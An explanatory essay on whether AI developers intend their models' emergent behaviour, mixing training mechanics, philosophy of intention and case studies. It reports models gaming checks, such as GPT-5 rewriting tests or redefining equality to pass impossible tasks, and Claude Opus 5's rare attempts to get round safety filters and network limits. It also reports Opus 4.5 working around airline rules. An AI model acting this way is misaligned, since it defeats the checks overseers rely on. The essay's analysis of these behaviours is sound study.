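# Whether frontier AI developers intend the unexpected behaviour of their models, and how to judge it

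## How training produces behaviour that nobody specified

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability. Sometimes one of their models does something striking, such as flattering users excessively or breaking out of the computing environment in which it was being tested, and the company says that it did not intend this. Such a statement is fairly easy to check for ordinary software, because a programmer wrote the instructions that the program follows, and an investigator can read them and ask the programmer what they were for. A large AI model contains no such instructions. The company sets up data, tasks and scores, and a training algorithm adjusts a very large set of numbers until the results improve. Behaviour that training produces and the developers did not specify is called "emergent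 behaviour". What it could mean for a company to intend such behaviour, or not to, depends a good deal on how much of the process the company controls.

### How developers make a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the field for policymakers, says that AI models, unlike conventional software, learn from data "instead of relying on hand-written instructions". Development has several stages, and developers have more control over the result in some than in others.

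In pretraining, a network of simple processing units works through billions or trillions of examples. A language model learns to predict what comes next in a text. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly changes the strengths of the connections between the units (the "weights") so that the next prediction is closer. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers choose the data, the filters, the design of the network and the length of the run, but not which patterns the network learns. They can make a model less likely to learn about a dangerous subject by leaving out documents on it, but they cannot select its abilities individually. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 (a developer's published report on a model's abilities, tests and risks) describes this stage only by its inputs: public web pages, public and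 private datasets, text generated by other models, and methods for removing duplicates and unwanted material.

Pretraining produces a "base model", which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. They choose every example, and to that extent they state directly what they want. But they can only influence how the model generalises to situations the examples don't cover.

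In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task without example answers, the attempt receives a score, and the algorithm makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. This score, called the reward, stands in for what the developers want. Sometimes it is based on people's preferences between two answers. For mathematics and programming, it usually comes from an automatic check of whether the answer is right or the program passes its tests. Developers choose the tasks, the tools the model can use and the scoring rule, but they leave the model to work out how to score well. Often this is why they use reinforcement learning, since they want methods that they could not have written down themselves.

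People also do some of the selecting. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers typically alternate between this later training and testing until the results meet their specifications. Anthropic keeps "snapshots" of a model at various points and tests them. If a behaviour shows up in those tests and remains in the released version, somebody had a chance to notice it and act on it, though they had no such chance with the millions of small weight changes that produced it.

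After training, developers add the product settings: the system prompt (standing instructions placed before every conversation), filters, and the software that lets a model use tools. Developers write these directly, so this stage looks most like programming, although how a model responds to a written instruction is itself a product of training. Developers can change the settings quickly. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its new models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It said that changes to the system prompt of its chat site had largely dealt with this, and that a remedy in training would have to wait for later models. A few sentences of instruction can greatly change a model's behaviour. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass.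 OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 92% of one set of tasks under a loosely worded prompt, and on 1% when the prompt told it to stop and point out faulty tests.

### Reward hacking, and the folly of rewarding A

The weak point is the gap between the reward and what developers want. OpenAI described this gap years ago in *faulty reward functions*, a post on a game-playing agent that scored on average 20 percent higher than human players by a route its developers had not wanted. The post explains that it is often hard to capture exactly what an agent should do, so developers fall back on "imperfect but easily measured proxies". Earning the score by a route the developers did not want is called reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) separates it from the broader "specification gaming", in which a system meets the letter of an objective but misses its purpose. In reward hacking proper, the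 exploit targets the measuring mechanism. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also counts a quieter form, in which a model neglects aspects of quality that nobody measures.

The clearest cases come from programming. Some models that Zhong and colleagues tested rewrote the tests after being explicitly told not to. Others obeyed that instruction but redefined the "equals" sign so that any comparison came out true, or wrote code that recognised the particular test and returned the result needed to pass.

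Students of management know the problem well. Steven Kerr's *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1995), an update of his 1975 paper, describes organisations whose rewards encourage the conduct they are trying to discourage. In one case, an insurance company wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately, and it measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Because customers complained about underpayments but rarely about overpayments, new clerks soon learned the office rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!" The measure led clerks to overpay, though no manager wanted this or told them to do it.

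Kerr gives four causes for such systems, and two of them apply almost unchanged to AI training: managers like simple, quantifiable standards, and they reward what is easy to see. A suite of automatic tests is both quantifiable and easy to see. The analogy is limited because Kerr's clerks understood the scheme and acted in their own interest, whereas reinforcement learning can reinforce a workaround without the model understanding it. The workaround only has to happen occasionally and score better than the alternative.

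### A worked example of selection

The numbers that follow are an illustration and come from no real training run. Take a programming task that is impossible because its tests contradict its instructions. The model can stop and report the problem, and the scoring program gives it 0, since the tests did not pass. Or it can try a workaround, which succeeds with probability q and then earns 1. Call the chance that it tries the workaround p. The average reward is

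p × q + (1 − p) × 0.

Training nudges the model in whichever direction raises this average. Suppose that one adjustable number inside the model sets p, by way of the S-shaped logistic curve that keeps a probability between 0 and 1. Raising that number a little raises p at a rate of p(1 − p), and each unit of p gained is worth the difference between what the workaround earns on average and what stopping earns. The push towards the workaround is therefore

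p(1 − p)(q − 0).

If the model tries the workaround once in a hundred attempts (p = 0.01), and the workaround succeeds once in fifty tries (q = 0.02), the push towards it is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.02 = +0.000198. Training favours the workaround even though it nearly always fails, because stopping earns nothing. The push is tiny, but training repeats it, and it grows as the model tries the workaround more often. At p = 0.5 it is 0.005, about 25 times as strong.

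If an honest stop instead earns 0.05, the last bracket becomes (0.02 − 0.05) and the push becomes −0.000297, so the workaround becomes steadily rarer as training continues. The developers may have hoped for the same thing in both versions, a model that stops and tells someone, but their hopes affect the formula only through the reward.

Two variations show how easily people can misjudge the sign of the push. If the model gets better at workarounds, so that q rises to 0.10, the push is +0.000495 even with the 0.05 for stopping, so the scoring rule no longer works although nobody has changed it. If stopping earns 0 again and a monitor catches half of the successful workarounds and scores those at 0 too, the push halves to +0.000099 but keeps the same direction. In the original case, the model behaves well 99 times in 100 although nothing rewards it for doing so, and Kerr calls an employer who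 gets good behaviour in this way "only a fortunate bystander".

Real training is messier because one set of weights serves every task. Training on impossible programming problems may therefore change behaviour elsewhere, and only a company's own training records can show the direction of the change in a particular case. But there is some outside evidence that the mechanism operates in practice. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* compares two related models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, V3 and R1-Zero, on identical tasks. R1-Zero had much heavier reinforcement learning. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* reports exploitation rates of 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* calls this strong evidence of a link between reinforcement learning and reward hacking, while *EvalSafetyGap* calls it suggestive. "Suggestive" seems the better word for a single pair of models from one family,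 though a twentyfold difference is hard to dismiss.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) goes further and concludes, from experiments in small simulated worlds, that reward hacking is a structural consequence of optimising stand-in objectives with capable models, rather than an accident of particular training choices. The worked example supports this if "structural" means that the pressure is always there, but the programming experiments are evidence against the stronger reading, that developers can do little about the rate. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the impossible tasks in a more realistic set. When they let the model leave the task by flagging it for a human, the figure fell to 9%, though the same option made much less difference for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests from the models brought successful cheating close to zero, but it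 also lowered performance on ordinary, solvable tasks. These experiments measured finished models, so they give p after training but don't show how training changed it. They do show that developers' choices can affect the rate.

Training can produce stranger behaviour than a habit of editing tests. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) examined three openly available models for an internal signal of a task going badly, derived from everyday stories that contained no cheating. On hard or impossible programming tasks, the signal rose over the steps leading up to a reward hack. In one model, Qwen, moderate damping of the signal reduced the cheating, but stronger damping made the model read failing tests as passing. In another, GPT-OSS, the signal did not distinguish runs that ended in a hack from runs that ended in honest failure. If the connection holds, it is a very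 clear case of unspecified behaviour, because no engineer set out to link a pattern learned from stories about bad days to tampering with a test file.

### Ability, tendency, act and outcome

When a company calls something unintended, it may be referring to any of four things, and the claim can be true of one but false of another.

Anthropic says that it did not specifically train Claude Opus 5 for cyber tasks and that the model's skill in them "likely reflects general capability gains rather than targeted training". If this is true, it explains how the model gained the skill, but not whether the skill was a surprise. Finding a security flaw in a program takes much of the same ability as repairing one, and Anthropic certainly wanted the model to be better at programming.

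A tendency is how often a model does something in a given kind of situation; the p of the worked example is one. Developers measure tendencies and try to shift them. Anthropic (2025), for example, included a test called "Claude Code Impossible Tasks" in the system card for Claude Opus 4, as part of its work on reward hacking. Developers also try to strengthen some tendencies. The essay *Models Are Designed to Persist, Reason, and Coordinate*, from August 2026, quotes an OpenAI job listing in which the company's training team describes its product as "persistent, proactive intelligence". The essay argues that press reports of AI agents (models connected to tools so that they can act over many steps) "going rogue" leave out the years of work that companies put into making agents persistent. The listing is good evidence that OpenAI aimed at persistence, but a company can want a tendency in general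 without wanting everything it leads to in marginal cases. The essay's case is weaker where it treats the listing as evidence that OpenAI also wanted its models to keep going past barriers meant to stop them.

While Anthropic was using Opus 5 internally, its monitoring caught occasional attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions, and more rarely attempts to reach a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic judged that the model made these attempts to complete the user's task, not to pursue a separate goal of its own. Nobody at Anthropic chose any of them. But a rate just under 0.01% would still mean nearly a hundred attempts per million completions, so a company that knows the rate and the volume can expect such attempts without being able to predict any particular one.

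Much of an act's outcome depends on things outside the model. A model may try to reach a forbidden server from inside a sandbox, an environment meant to keep its actions from reaching other systems. The attempt is only recorded in a log if the sandbox holds, but it becomes an intrusion into another company's systems if the sandbox fails. People decide quite directly how strong the sandbox is and whether anyone watches the log, whatever one thinks about training.

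### Why "not programmed" does not mean "not intended"

Developers can intend a behaviour without writing rules for it. No engineer at these companies wrote rules for explaining a contract or finding the bug in a stranger's code, yet the companies sell models that do both. Almost nothing these models do was written as an instruction, so the lack of one doesn't show that a behaviour was unintended.

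In a customer-service test in late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found a way around rules that did not allow a customer's flights to be changed directly. It upgraded the cabin first and then changed the flights, as the blog post *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025) describes. The test counted this as a failure. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5* reproduces Anthropic's response. The company acknowledged that such workarounds had "emerged without explicit instruction", and said that they stopped when the rules were worded more explicitly. It also praised this one as the kind of creative problem solving its customers valued, while granting that a clever path around a constraint could count as reward hacking in other contexts. Anthropic had neither programmed nor anticipated the behaviour, but was pleased with it. Its praise suggests that it wanted the broader disposition behind the workaround,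 though this doesn't prove that it sought this particular one. It also suggests that the same disposition would have been called reward hacking if the constraint had mattered more.

The fact that training rewarded a behaviour doesn't show that the company wanted it, either. The insurance company rewarded overpayments without wanting them. But Kerr also lists hypocrisy as a cause, since some rewarders may have been getting the behaviour they wanted all along, whatever they claimed. Boettger and Greer (1994) replied in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that modern organisations often serve two contradictory goals at once and may have sound reasons to reward one while hoping for the other. An AI company that rewards finished tasks and hopes for respect for limits might fit any of these descriptions, and the reward would look the same in each case. Distinguishing between a mistake,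 a pretence and a deliberate trade-off requires knowing what the people in charge wanted and what they had reason to expect.

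## What it means for a company to intend a behaviour

When a company releases a model with a known fault, its statement that it did not intend the fault can be true if "intend" means "aim at" and false if it means "expect". Similarly, a patient may take a strong painkiller for her pain, knowing that it will make her drowsy. She expects the drowsiness but isn't aiming at it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy begins its entry on intention with three uses of the word: intending to do something in the future, doing one thing with the further intention of achieving another, and doing something intentionally. A company that says it did not intend a behaviour could be denying any of these.

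### Bratman's two bombers

The philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished aiming at a result from expecting it with an example of two bomber pilots, which Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school because killing the children in it will terrorise the enemy population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, and knows that this will also destroy the school next door and kill the children inside. He has worried about this a lot and concluded that the military gain outweighs the deaths. Both pilots know that children will die, but Terror Bomber intends the deaths as a means to victory, while Strategic Bomber expects them as a side effect.

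Bratman was mainly interested in the psychology of the case. The principle of double effect, which goes back at least to Thomas Aquinas, adds the moral claim that it can be permissible to knowingly cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. One can accept that the pilots have different intentions and still think both act wrongly. Likewise, showing that a company caused a harm as a side effect does not excuse it.

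In his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman gave three marks of an intention, and Terror Bomber's attitude to the deaths has all of them. He has to work out means, such as when to attack so that the school is full. He has to rule out conflicting plans, so he has a reason not to move troops if that would lead the enemy to evacuate the school. And he adjusts his effort to secure the result, changing course if he learns that the children are in another building. Strategic Bomber does none of this. If the enemy evacuates the school, he bombs the plant as planned and is probably relieved. The marks reflect Bratman's view that intentions are parts of plans. According to a review of his *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this view requires people to fill in a sketchy plan when the time comes, keep it compatible with their other plans,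 and drop it only for a special reason.

An investigator could turn each mark into a question for an AI laboratory. Suppose its model flatters users. Did anyone look for ways to make the model more flattering, such as commissioning training examples or trying different scoring rules? Did anyone reject an otherwise good change because it would have made the model less flattering? When a later snapshot flattered users less, did anyone try to restore the flattery? An investigator could answer these questions much better from experiment logs and internal messages than from a statement of the company's values.

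Reinforcement learning complicates the last of these marks. If users' approval is part of the reward and flattery wins approval, the algorithm will restore any flattery that fades, even if nobody at the company notices. From outside, this looks like a determined effort to keep the flattery, but the marks are evidence of intention only when people show them. An investigator therefore has to find out whether anyone knew that the reward favoured flattery and chose to leave it unchanged.

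A committee that reads a report on a model's faults and approves the release seems to have decided on the whole package, faults included. If people intend whatever they decide on, the committee intends the faults. Rozeboom's *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation* describes two ways to avoid this conclusion. Gilbert Harman and Stewart Goetz deny that the decision covers the whole package, whereas Bratman denies that people intend everything they decide on. Bratman's answer seems to fit companies better, because a release review exists so that people can decide knowing the risks. If he is right, a signature on a risk report proves that the signatory knew about the fault, but not that anyone wanted it.

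### A formal definition and two invented releases

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, express a similar idea mathematically. They assume an agent who picks the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Roughly, the agent intends an effect if some alternative would have been at least as good had the effect occurred anyway. More exactly, take an action a, a set of effects O, and a "reference set" of alternatives with which to compare a. The agent intends to affect everything in O if

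value of a ≤ value of the best alternative, with O fixed as a would have left it,

and if this fails for every smaller set of effects inside O. The condition about smaller sets (the "minimality" condition) keeps out effects that are merely along for the ride.

Intending a particular result requires more than intending to affect something. A surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives. If the patient dies on the table, the surgeon did not intend the death, because it was not the result the surgeon valued most among those the surgeon thought possible.

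Two invented releases illustrate the definition. The numbers represent value to the company in arbitrary units. In the "flattery release", a new model flatters its users, who come back more often, which adds 5. Releasing the model subtracts 1. In the "coding release", the new model is better at programming, which adds 5, but it also flatters users, which puts customers off and subtracts 1. Each release is worth 4 overall, and the only alternative is to release nothing.

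| Effects that would have occurred anyway | Value of not releasing, flattery release | Value of not releasing, coding release |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Flattery | 5 | −1 |
| Better coding | does not arise | 5 |
| Both | does not arise | 4 |

In the flattery release, if the flattery had occurred anyway, the company would have had no reason to release the model, since it could have had the 5 without losing the 1. It therefore intends the flattery. In the coding release, if the flattery had occurred anyway, the company would have been at −1 if it did nothing, and it would still have released the model to get the better coding. If the better coding had occurred anyway, it would have had no reason to release the model. It therefore intends the better coding and not the flattery.

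The bottom row shows why the definition needs the minimality condition. With both effects fixed, not releasing is worth 5 − 1 = 4, the same as releasing, so the pair passes the main test. Flattery is excluded only because better coding passes by itself. Both companies knew the same thing about flattery, released a flattering model and gained the same amount, but only one of them intended the flattery.

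Real motives are often mixed. Suppose that better coding brings a company 5, flattery brings 2 and release costs 1, so release is worth 6. If the company would get just one of these effects without releasing, it would still gain by releasing, because not releasing would be worth only 5 or 2. If it would get both anyway, not releasing would be worth 7 and release would be pointless, so the company intends both. Now suppose flattery brings only 0.5, so release is worth 4.5. Getting better coding anyway would be worth 5, which is enough to make release pointless, so the company profits from the flattery without intending it. With these numbers, the company intends the flattery only if it brings more than release costs. A company that says a profitable side effect played no part in its decision is claiming that the effect fell below a threshold like this one.

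What someone intends also depends on which alternatives we compare their choice with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe someone who can save George, save both Tom and Jim, or do nothing. He saves George because saving the other two would ruin his new shoes. Compared with doing nothing, he intends to save George. His concern for the shoes becomes apparent only when the alternatives include saving Tom and Jim.

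The coding release has the same structure if the company could also retrain the model to remove the flattery, but the delay would reduce the value of that option by 2, from 5 to 3. Releasing at once is worth 4, so the company still prefers it. If the delay didn't reduce the value, the company would choose to retrain. So it intends to avoid the delay, while the flattery remains a side effect. The company could truthfully say "We did not intend the flattery", but it would be omitting that it chose speed over a repair.

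Someone can also define an aim so narrowly that it excludes closely linked effects. McMahan reports an argument by Jonathan Bennett that even a terror bomber need only intend that the civilians appear dead for long enough to frighten the government. A company could likewise say that it wanted users to feel appreciated, not to overrate their own work. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the verdict depends on whether the analyst treats two such effects as one variable or two. Separating the two effects looks like special pleading when praise can hardly work without misleading people.

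Blame is a separate matter in their account, and it doesn't require intention. An agent's degree of blame for a harm, relative to an alternative, is

increase in the probability of harm × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N,

where N sets how little weight cost receives. If releasing now makes some harm 30 percentage points more likely than retraining would, retraining costs 2 more, and N is 10, the degree of blame is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The probabilities needn't be the ones that the agent believed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warnings that came with it, and they judge him by the probabilities he would have had if he had read them.

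### What people call intentional

Most people do not keep to the philosophers' distinction. In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants profit. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The second story is the same except that the programme helps the environment. Among those who read the first story, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while 77% of those who read the second said he did not help it intentionally.

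Knobe repeated the experiment with 42 people and a story about a lieutenant who sends soldiers up a hill without caring what happens to them. When the order put the soldiers in the line of fire, 77% called this intentional, and when it took them out of the line of fire, 70% said it was not. Across both experiments, participants' ratings averaged 4.8 out of 6 for blame and 1.4 for praise. Knobe suggested that this difference may explain the difference in what people call intentional.

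Researchers disagree about whether this reflects our concept of intentional action. *The Knobe Effect*, a review, divides the explanations into those that appeal to that concept and those that do not. In a later reply to Adams and Steadman, Knobe notes that they accept his finding about ordinary speech but question what it shows. People may say "intentionally" because "not intentionally" would sound like an excuse.

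A company and its critics can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether it acted intentionally. Knobe's participants knew that the chairman wanted only profit, so they were not guessing at a hidden aim. If most people in a survey said that an AI company harmed users intentionally, we would therefore learn little about what the company was aiming at, and more about whether they thought it had foreseen the harm and should have cared. Knobe's stories are limited, though, because both the chairman and the lieutenant say that they don't care at all, which few companies say. Knobe did not test someone like Strategic Bomber, who worries and then goes ahead.

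### Is the purpose of a system what it does?

The British management consultant Stafford Beer held that the purpose of a system is what it does, a popular maxim that would make it unnecessary to look for aims at all. He repeated it in a 2001 address at the University of Valladolid, published as *What is cybernetics?* (Beer, 2002), and called it a better starting point than "the familiar attributions of good intention". One of his examples was a car company that moved spare parts slowly between garages. The company may have done this to tie up less capital, but Beer, waiting for his car, saw a system for not supplying spare parts. He accepted that an observer attributes the purpose, so the maxim is a poor guide to what anyone at the car company wanted.

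Later writers have taken this idea further. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, recommends starting from the assumption that a system's results are exactly what it was designed to produce. Applied to AI, this assumption would mean that every persistent fault in a model was a design goal.

Scott Alexander objected in 2025, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, to the maxim that "the purpose of a system is what it does" (POSIWID). A cancer hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients is trying to cure all of them, but cancer is hard to cure. The New York bus system emits billions of pounds of carbon dioxide, but its purpose is to move people around. In *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, he added that a theory of purpose should predict behaviour. The hospital would adopt a cheap and easy policy that raised its cure rate, and would fire anyone who proposed lowering the rate to keep it at two-thirds.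 This is very close to Bratman's mark of intention, which is adjusting effort to secure a result.

Reddy, in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*, replied that the hospital is the wrong kind of case because its failures come from the difficulty of the problem. In other cases, bad outcomes come from what an organisation rewards and penalises, and it could change the outcomes by changing those incentives. Reddy assigns goals to individuals and purposes to systems, so a system can have a purpose that nobody in it holds as a goal. That may be a useful way to talk about a training process, but it means giving up the claim that the company intended the result.

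The blogger nelhage (2025) separates two pieces of advice that people take from the maxim. The first is to study what a system does instead of what someone says it is for, which is sound advice for anyone examining a reward. The second is to treat a persistent harmful pattern as evidence of hidden intent, which nelhage considers useful but easy to overdo. For AI models, the strength of that evidence depends on whether the company knew about the pattern and had a workable way to stop it. If reward hacking persists after several serious attempts to fix it, it is weak evidence of intent, like the hospital's uncured patients.

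Leah Libresco Sargeant, a commenter quoted by Alexander, proposed a better test than the maxim, which is to ask whether the system would happily give up the bad effect if it could keep the good one. A company that would drop the flattery if it could keep everything else does not aim at flattery, though it may still have accepted it. Another commenter recalled a joke about a man who gets a new cat from the shelter each time coyotes eat the last one, and so is in effect feeding shelter cats to coyotes. He would keep his cats alive if doing so required nothing of him, but after the first few deaths he can't call the later ones a surprise.

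### Whose intention is the company's?

Alexander liked Sargeant's test but found it hard to apply to organisations. Suppose a charity's board would happily help the poor without paying the chief executive, but the chief executive would not. It is then unclear what "the charity" would do. AI companies have the same problem, and their knowledge is also divided among their staff. The engineers who design a reward may never see what the testers find, and the testers may not know why executives chose a release date.

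The philosopher Peter French argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that a company can have intentions because it has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of roles and levels and rules for recognising when a decision is the company's own. When a decision passes through that structure and serves the company's policies, the company has made it for the company's reasons, even if some of the people involved had their own. On this view, when the responsible committee approves a model's release, the company releases it intentionally. An engineer's private hope that the model will flatter people becomes the company's aim only if it enters the structure, for instance through an approved training goal.

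Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) showed why a company's view can differ from the views of its members. In an invented case of the kind the book discusses, three managers agree to delay a model's release if the model flatters users and such flattery is harmful. Ann believes both claims, Ben believes only the first, and Carla believes only the second. Each claim has majority support, but only Ann favours a delay. The managers will therefore release the model if they vote on the delay itself, but delay it if they vote on each claim separately. Their beliefs are the same in both cases, so the company's position depends on how it combines them.

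If testers recorded a fault, a careful company would have told the people deciding on release, and it is fair to judge the company as if it had. Like the doctor who didn't read the warnings, it is responsible for what it should have known. If only what reached the top counted, executives could stay innocent by not asking. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner make a related point about fishermen who together exhaust a fishery. Each has a low degree of blame because he can say, perhaps correctly, that his own restraint would have made no difference. Taken as a single agent, the group could have saved the fishery, so its degree of blame is close to 1. Engineers, testers and managers may all be able to say something similar to the fishermen about a release.

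What different employees know can together amount to a warning that the company should have noticed, but their individual wishes do not combine into a company plan. Evidence of a company's aim has to come from decisions it made as a company, or from work approved by people with the authority to direct that work.

### Five questions to ask in every case

A company may have aimed at a behaviour, as a goal or as a means to one. It may have foreseen the behaviour as an unsought side effect and not thought it reason enough to stop. Or it may have failed to foresee a behaviour that a careful developer with the same information would have expected. Some behaviour fits none of these categories. The law has its own grades of fault. Five questions help to distinguish the possibilities.

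1. What did the company aim at? The best evidence is work directed at producing the behaviour, or a refusal to make changes that would have reduced it. A general goal, such as a more persistent agent, is weaker evidence about any particular act.

2. What did training reward? A reward can favour a behaviour that nobody wanted, so the answer explains how the behaviour arose more reliably than it shows why the company set things up that way.

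3. What did the company know beforehand? Test results, staff warnings and earlier incidents all count. So does published research that a careful developer would have read.

4. What did the company release or keep running? Going ahead with knowledge of a fault suggests acceptance, especially if a repair was available and the main cost was delay. Without that knowledge, a release shows much less.

5. What did the company do on discovery? This is often the nearest thing to a real trial of Sargeant's test, since the company now knows about the effect and can try to remove it. Quick removal at a real cost counts against the idea that the company wanted the behaviour, although public anger can produce the same response. If the company leaves the behaviour in place, one has to ask whether it could have removed it, and what it would have lost by doing so.

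## Abilities that developers hoped for but did not specify

In January 2025, DeepSeek presented R1-Zero, a model that had become much better at mathematics and had begun to question its own work partway through a problem. Its developers had not specified this, but they celebrated it. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a report later published in *Nature*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain that they had hoped for something of the kind. They skipped the usual fine-tuning on example answers because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would hold the model back, and that freer reinforcement learning would do more to encourage "novel reasoning capabilities". Such cases are useful to compare with unwelcome behaviour, because a company has no reason to play down its part in abilities it welcomes.

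### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

Training began from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. Each question came in a short template with instructions to write the reasoning between two markers and then give an answer. The template did not specify what the reasoning should contain. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and a program scored each attempt on whether the final answer was right and whether it followed the format, but not on the quality of the reasoning.

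The algorithm then compared the 16 attempts with one another and gave each one the value

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards,

where the standard deviation measures how widely the rewards spread. Suppose that all 16 attempts follow the format, so that this part of the reward cancels out, and that four reach the right answer and earn 1. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is right, it gets +3.87. Everything the model wrote in an attempt shares that attempt's value. If a successful attempt contains a line such as "let me check that", the algorithm makes the line more likely along with the rest, whether or not anyone at DeepSeek had thought of self-checking.

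DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, the model's average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the human competitors' average. Its answers grew longer, and ten words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was nearly absent at first and became common only after about step 8,000. One intermediate version interrupted its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." Guo and colleagues called this an aha moment for them too.

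The developers attribute the longer reasoning solely to the model's own adaptation, "rather than external modifications", but their training details complicate this. At step 8,200 they doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 tokens (words or parts of words) to 65,536, and both length and accuracy jumped. "Wait" became common around the same time. Although the developers wrote none of the reasoning, they set the limit on its length.

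### Was the self-correction new?

R1-Zero could learn only from attempts that sometimes succeeded, so its training depended heavily on what the base model could already do. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 mathematics questions before any reinforcement learning. The base model already produced a fair number of self-reflections, including "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking." R1-Zero reflected more often, but answers with reflection were not necessarily more accurate. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites a similar finding of reflection at "epoch 0", before training had any effect, and concludes that reflection alone can't define an aha moment.

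Liu and colleagues also proposed a more mundane explanation for some of the growth in length. A common version of the training algorithm divides each attempt's value by its length. If one wrong answer has 1,000 tokens and another has 4,000, each token of the longer answer is discouraged only a quarter as much, so the model drifts towards long wrong answers. However, the formula that Guo and colleagues print does not include this division, so it is uncertain how much this bias affected R1-Zero.

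*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of where the word "wait" comes from. It examined 18 runs of R1-Zero-style training on models that hardly ever used the word. Accuracy on a set of maths problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet in 17 of the runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 uses per thousand tokens. One model's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, though its starting score was low partly because of the prompt format, and it wrote "wait" only four times in almost 2.4 million tokens. In OLMo-3, whose intermediate versions are public, the word became common during a middle stage of training, when the data included worked reasoning. Reinforcement learning then raised its frequency from about 5 to nearly 13 uses per thousand tokens. A different version of reinforcement learning, starting from the same model, did not produce a comparable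 increase.

These 18 runs started from Qwen and Mistral models, not DeepSeek's, and a model can check its work without writing "wait", although Kou and colleagues found no similar phrase taking its place. Still, the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing habit rather than creating a new one. DeepSeek reports in its appendix that the base model had seen a large volume of reasoning in its pretraining data, that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, and that this gave reinforcement learning plausible solutions to select from. Self-checking was therefore something like the workaround in the earlier worked example, a rare habit that became common because it tended to accompany a higher score. Developers would have found it hard to predict that the model would say "wait", but much easier to predict that rewarding right answers would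 strengthen whatever useful habits the base model already had.

### What DeepSeek kept and what it penalised

R1-Zero also sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single piece of reasoning. The base model had learned mostly from text in those two languages, and the reward did not depend on which one the model used. For the successor model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, the mixing grew steadily worse during training without this reward. Adding it kept the language consistent and maintained mathematics scores, but programming scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the lower scores to remove the mixing because people found the result easier to read. This is close to Sargeant's test of whether someone would happily give up an effect.

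DeepSeek took the opposite approach to self-checking. Before R1's reinforcement learning, it fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples, favouring those whose reasoning included reflection and verification. It also had the examples written in the first person. R1-Zero had tended to write "we" or avoid such pronouns, whereas R1 more often writes "I". Guo and colleagues say they did this mainly for the product, because users find the style more engaging. They concede that it may win unwarranted trust, and say that the vivid reasoning mostly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". DeepSeek had hoped for self-checking in R1-Zero only in general terms, but it chose training examples to produce it in R1.

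### What Anthropic's statement about Mythos Preview rules out

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a similar explanation for an ability that worried it. Its model Claude Mythos Preview could, when a user asked, find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write working attacks on them. Anthropic limited access to selected partners. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attributed the abilities to "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and added that the improvements that help a model repair flaws also help it exploit them.

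The claim rules out only a training programme whose stated purpose was to make this model good at writing attacks. The training may still have included similar tasks, such as hunting for bugs or testing a simulated network, and the pretraining text may have included security research. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, turned the claim into the much stronger one that Anthropic "didn’t train Claude Mythos Preview on security-related tasks".

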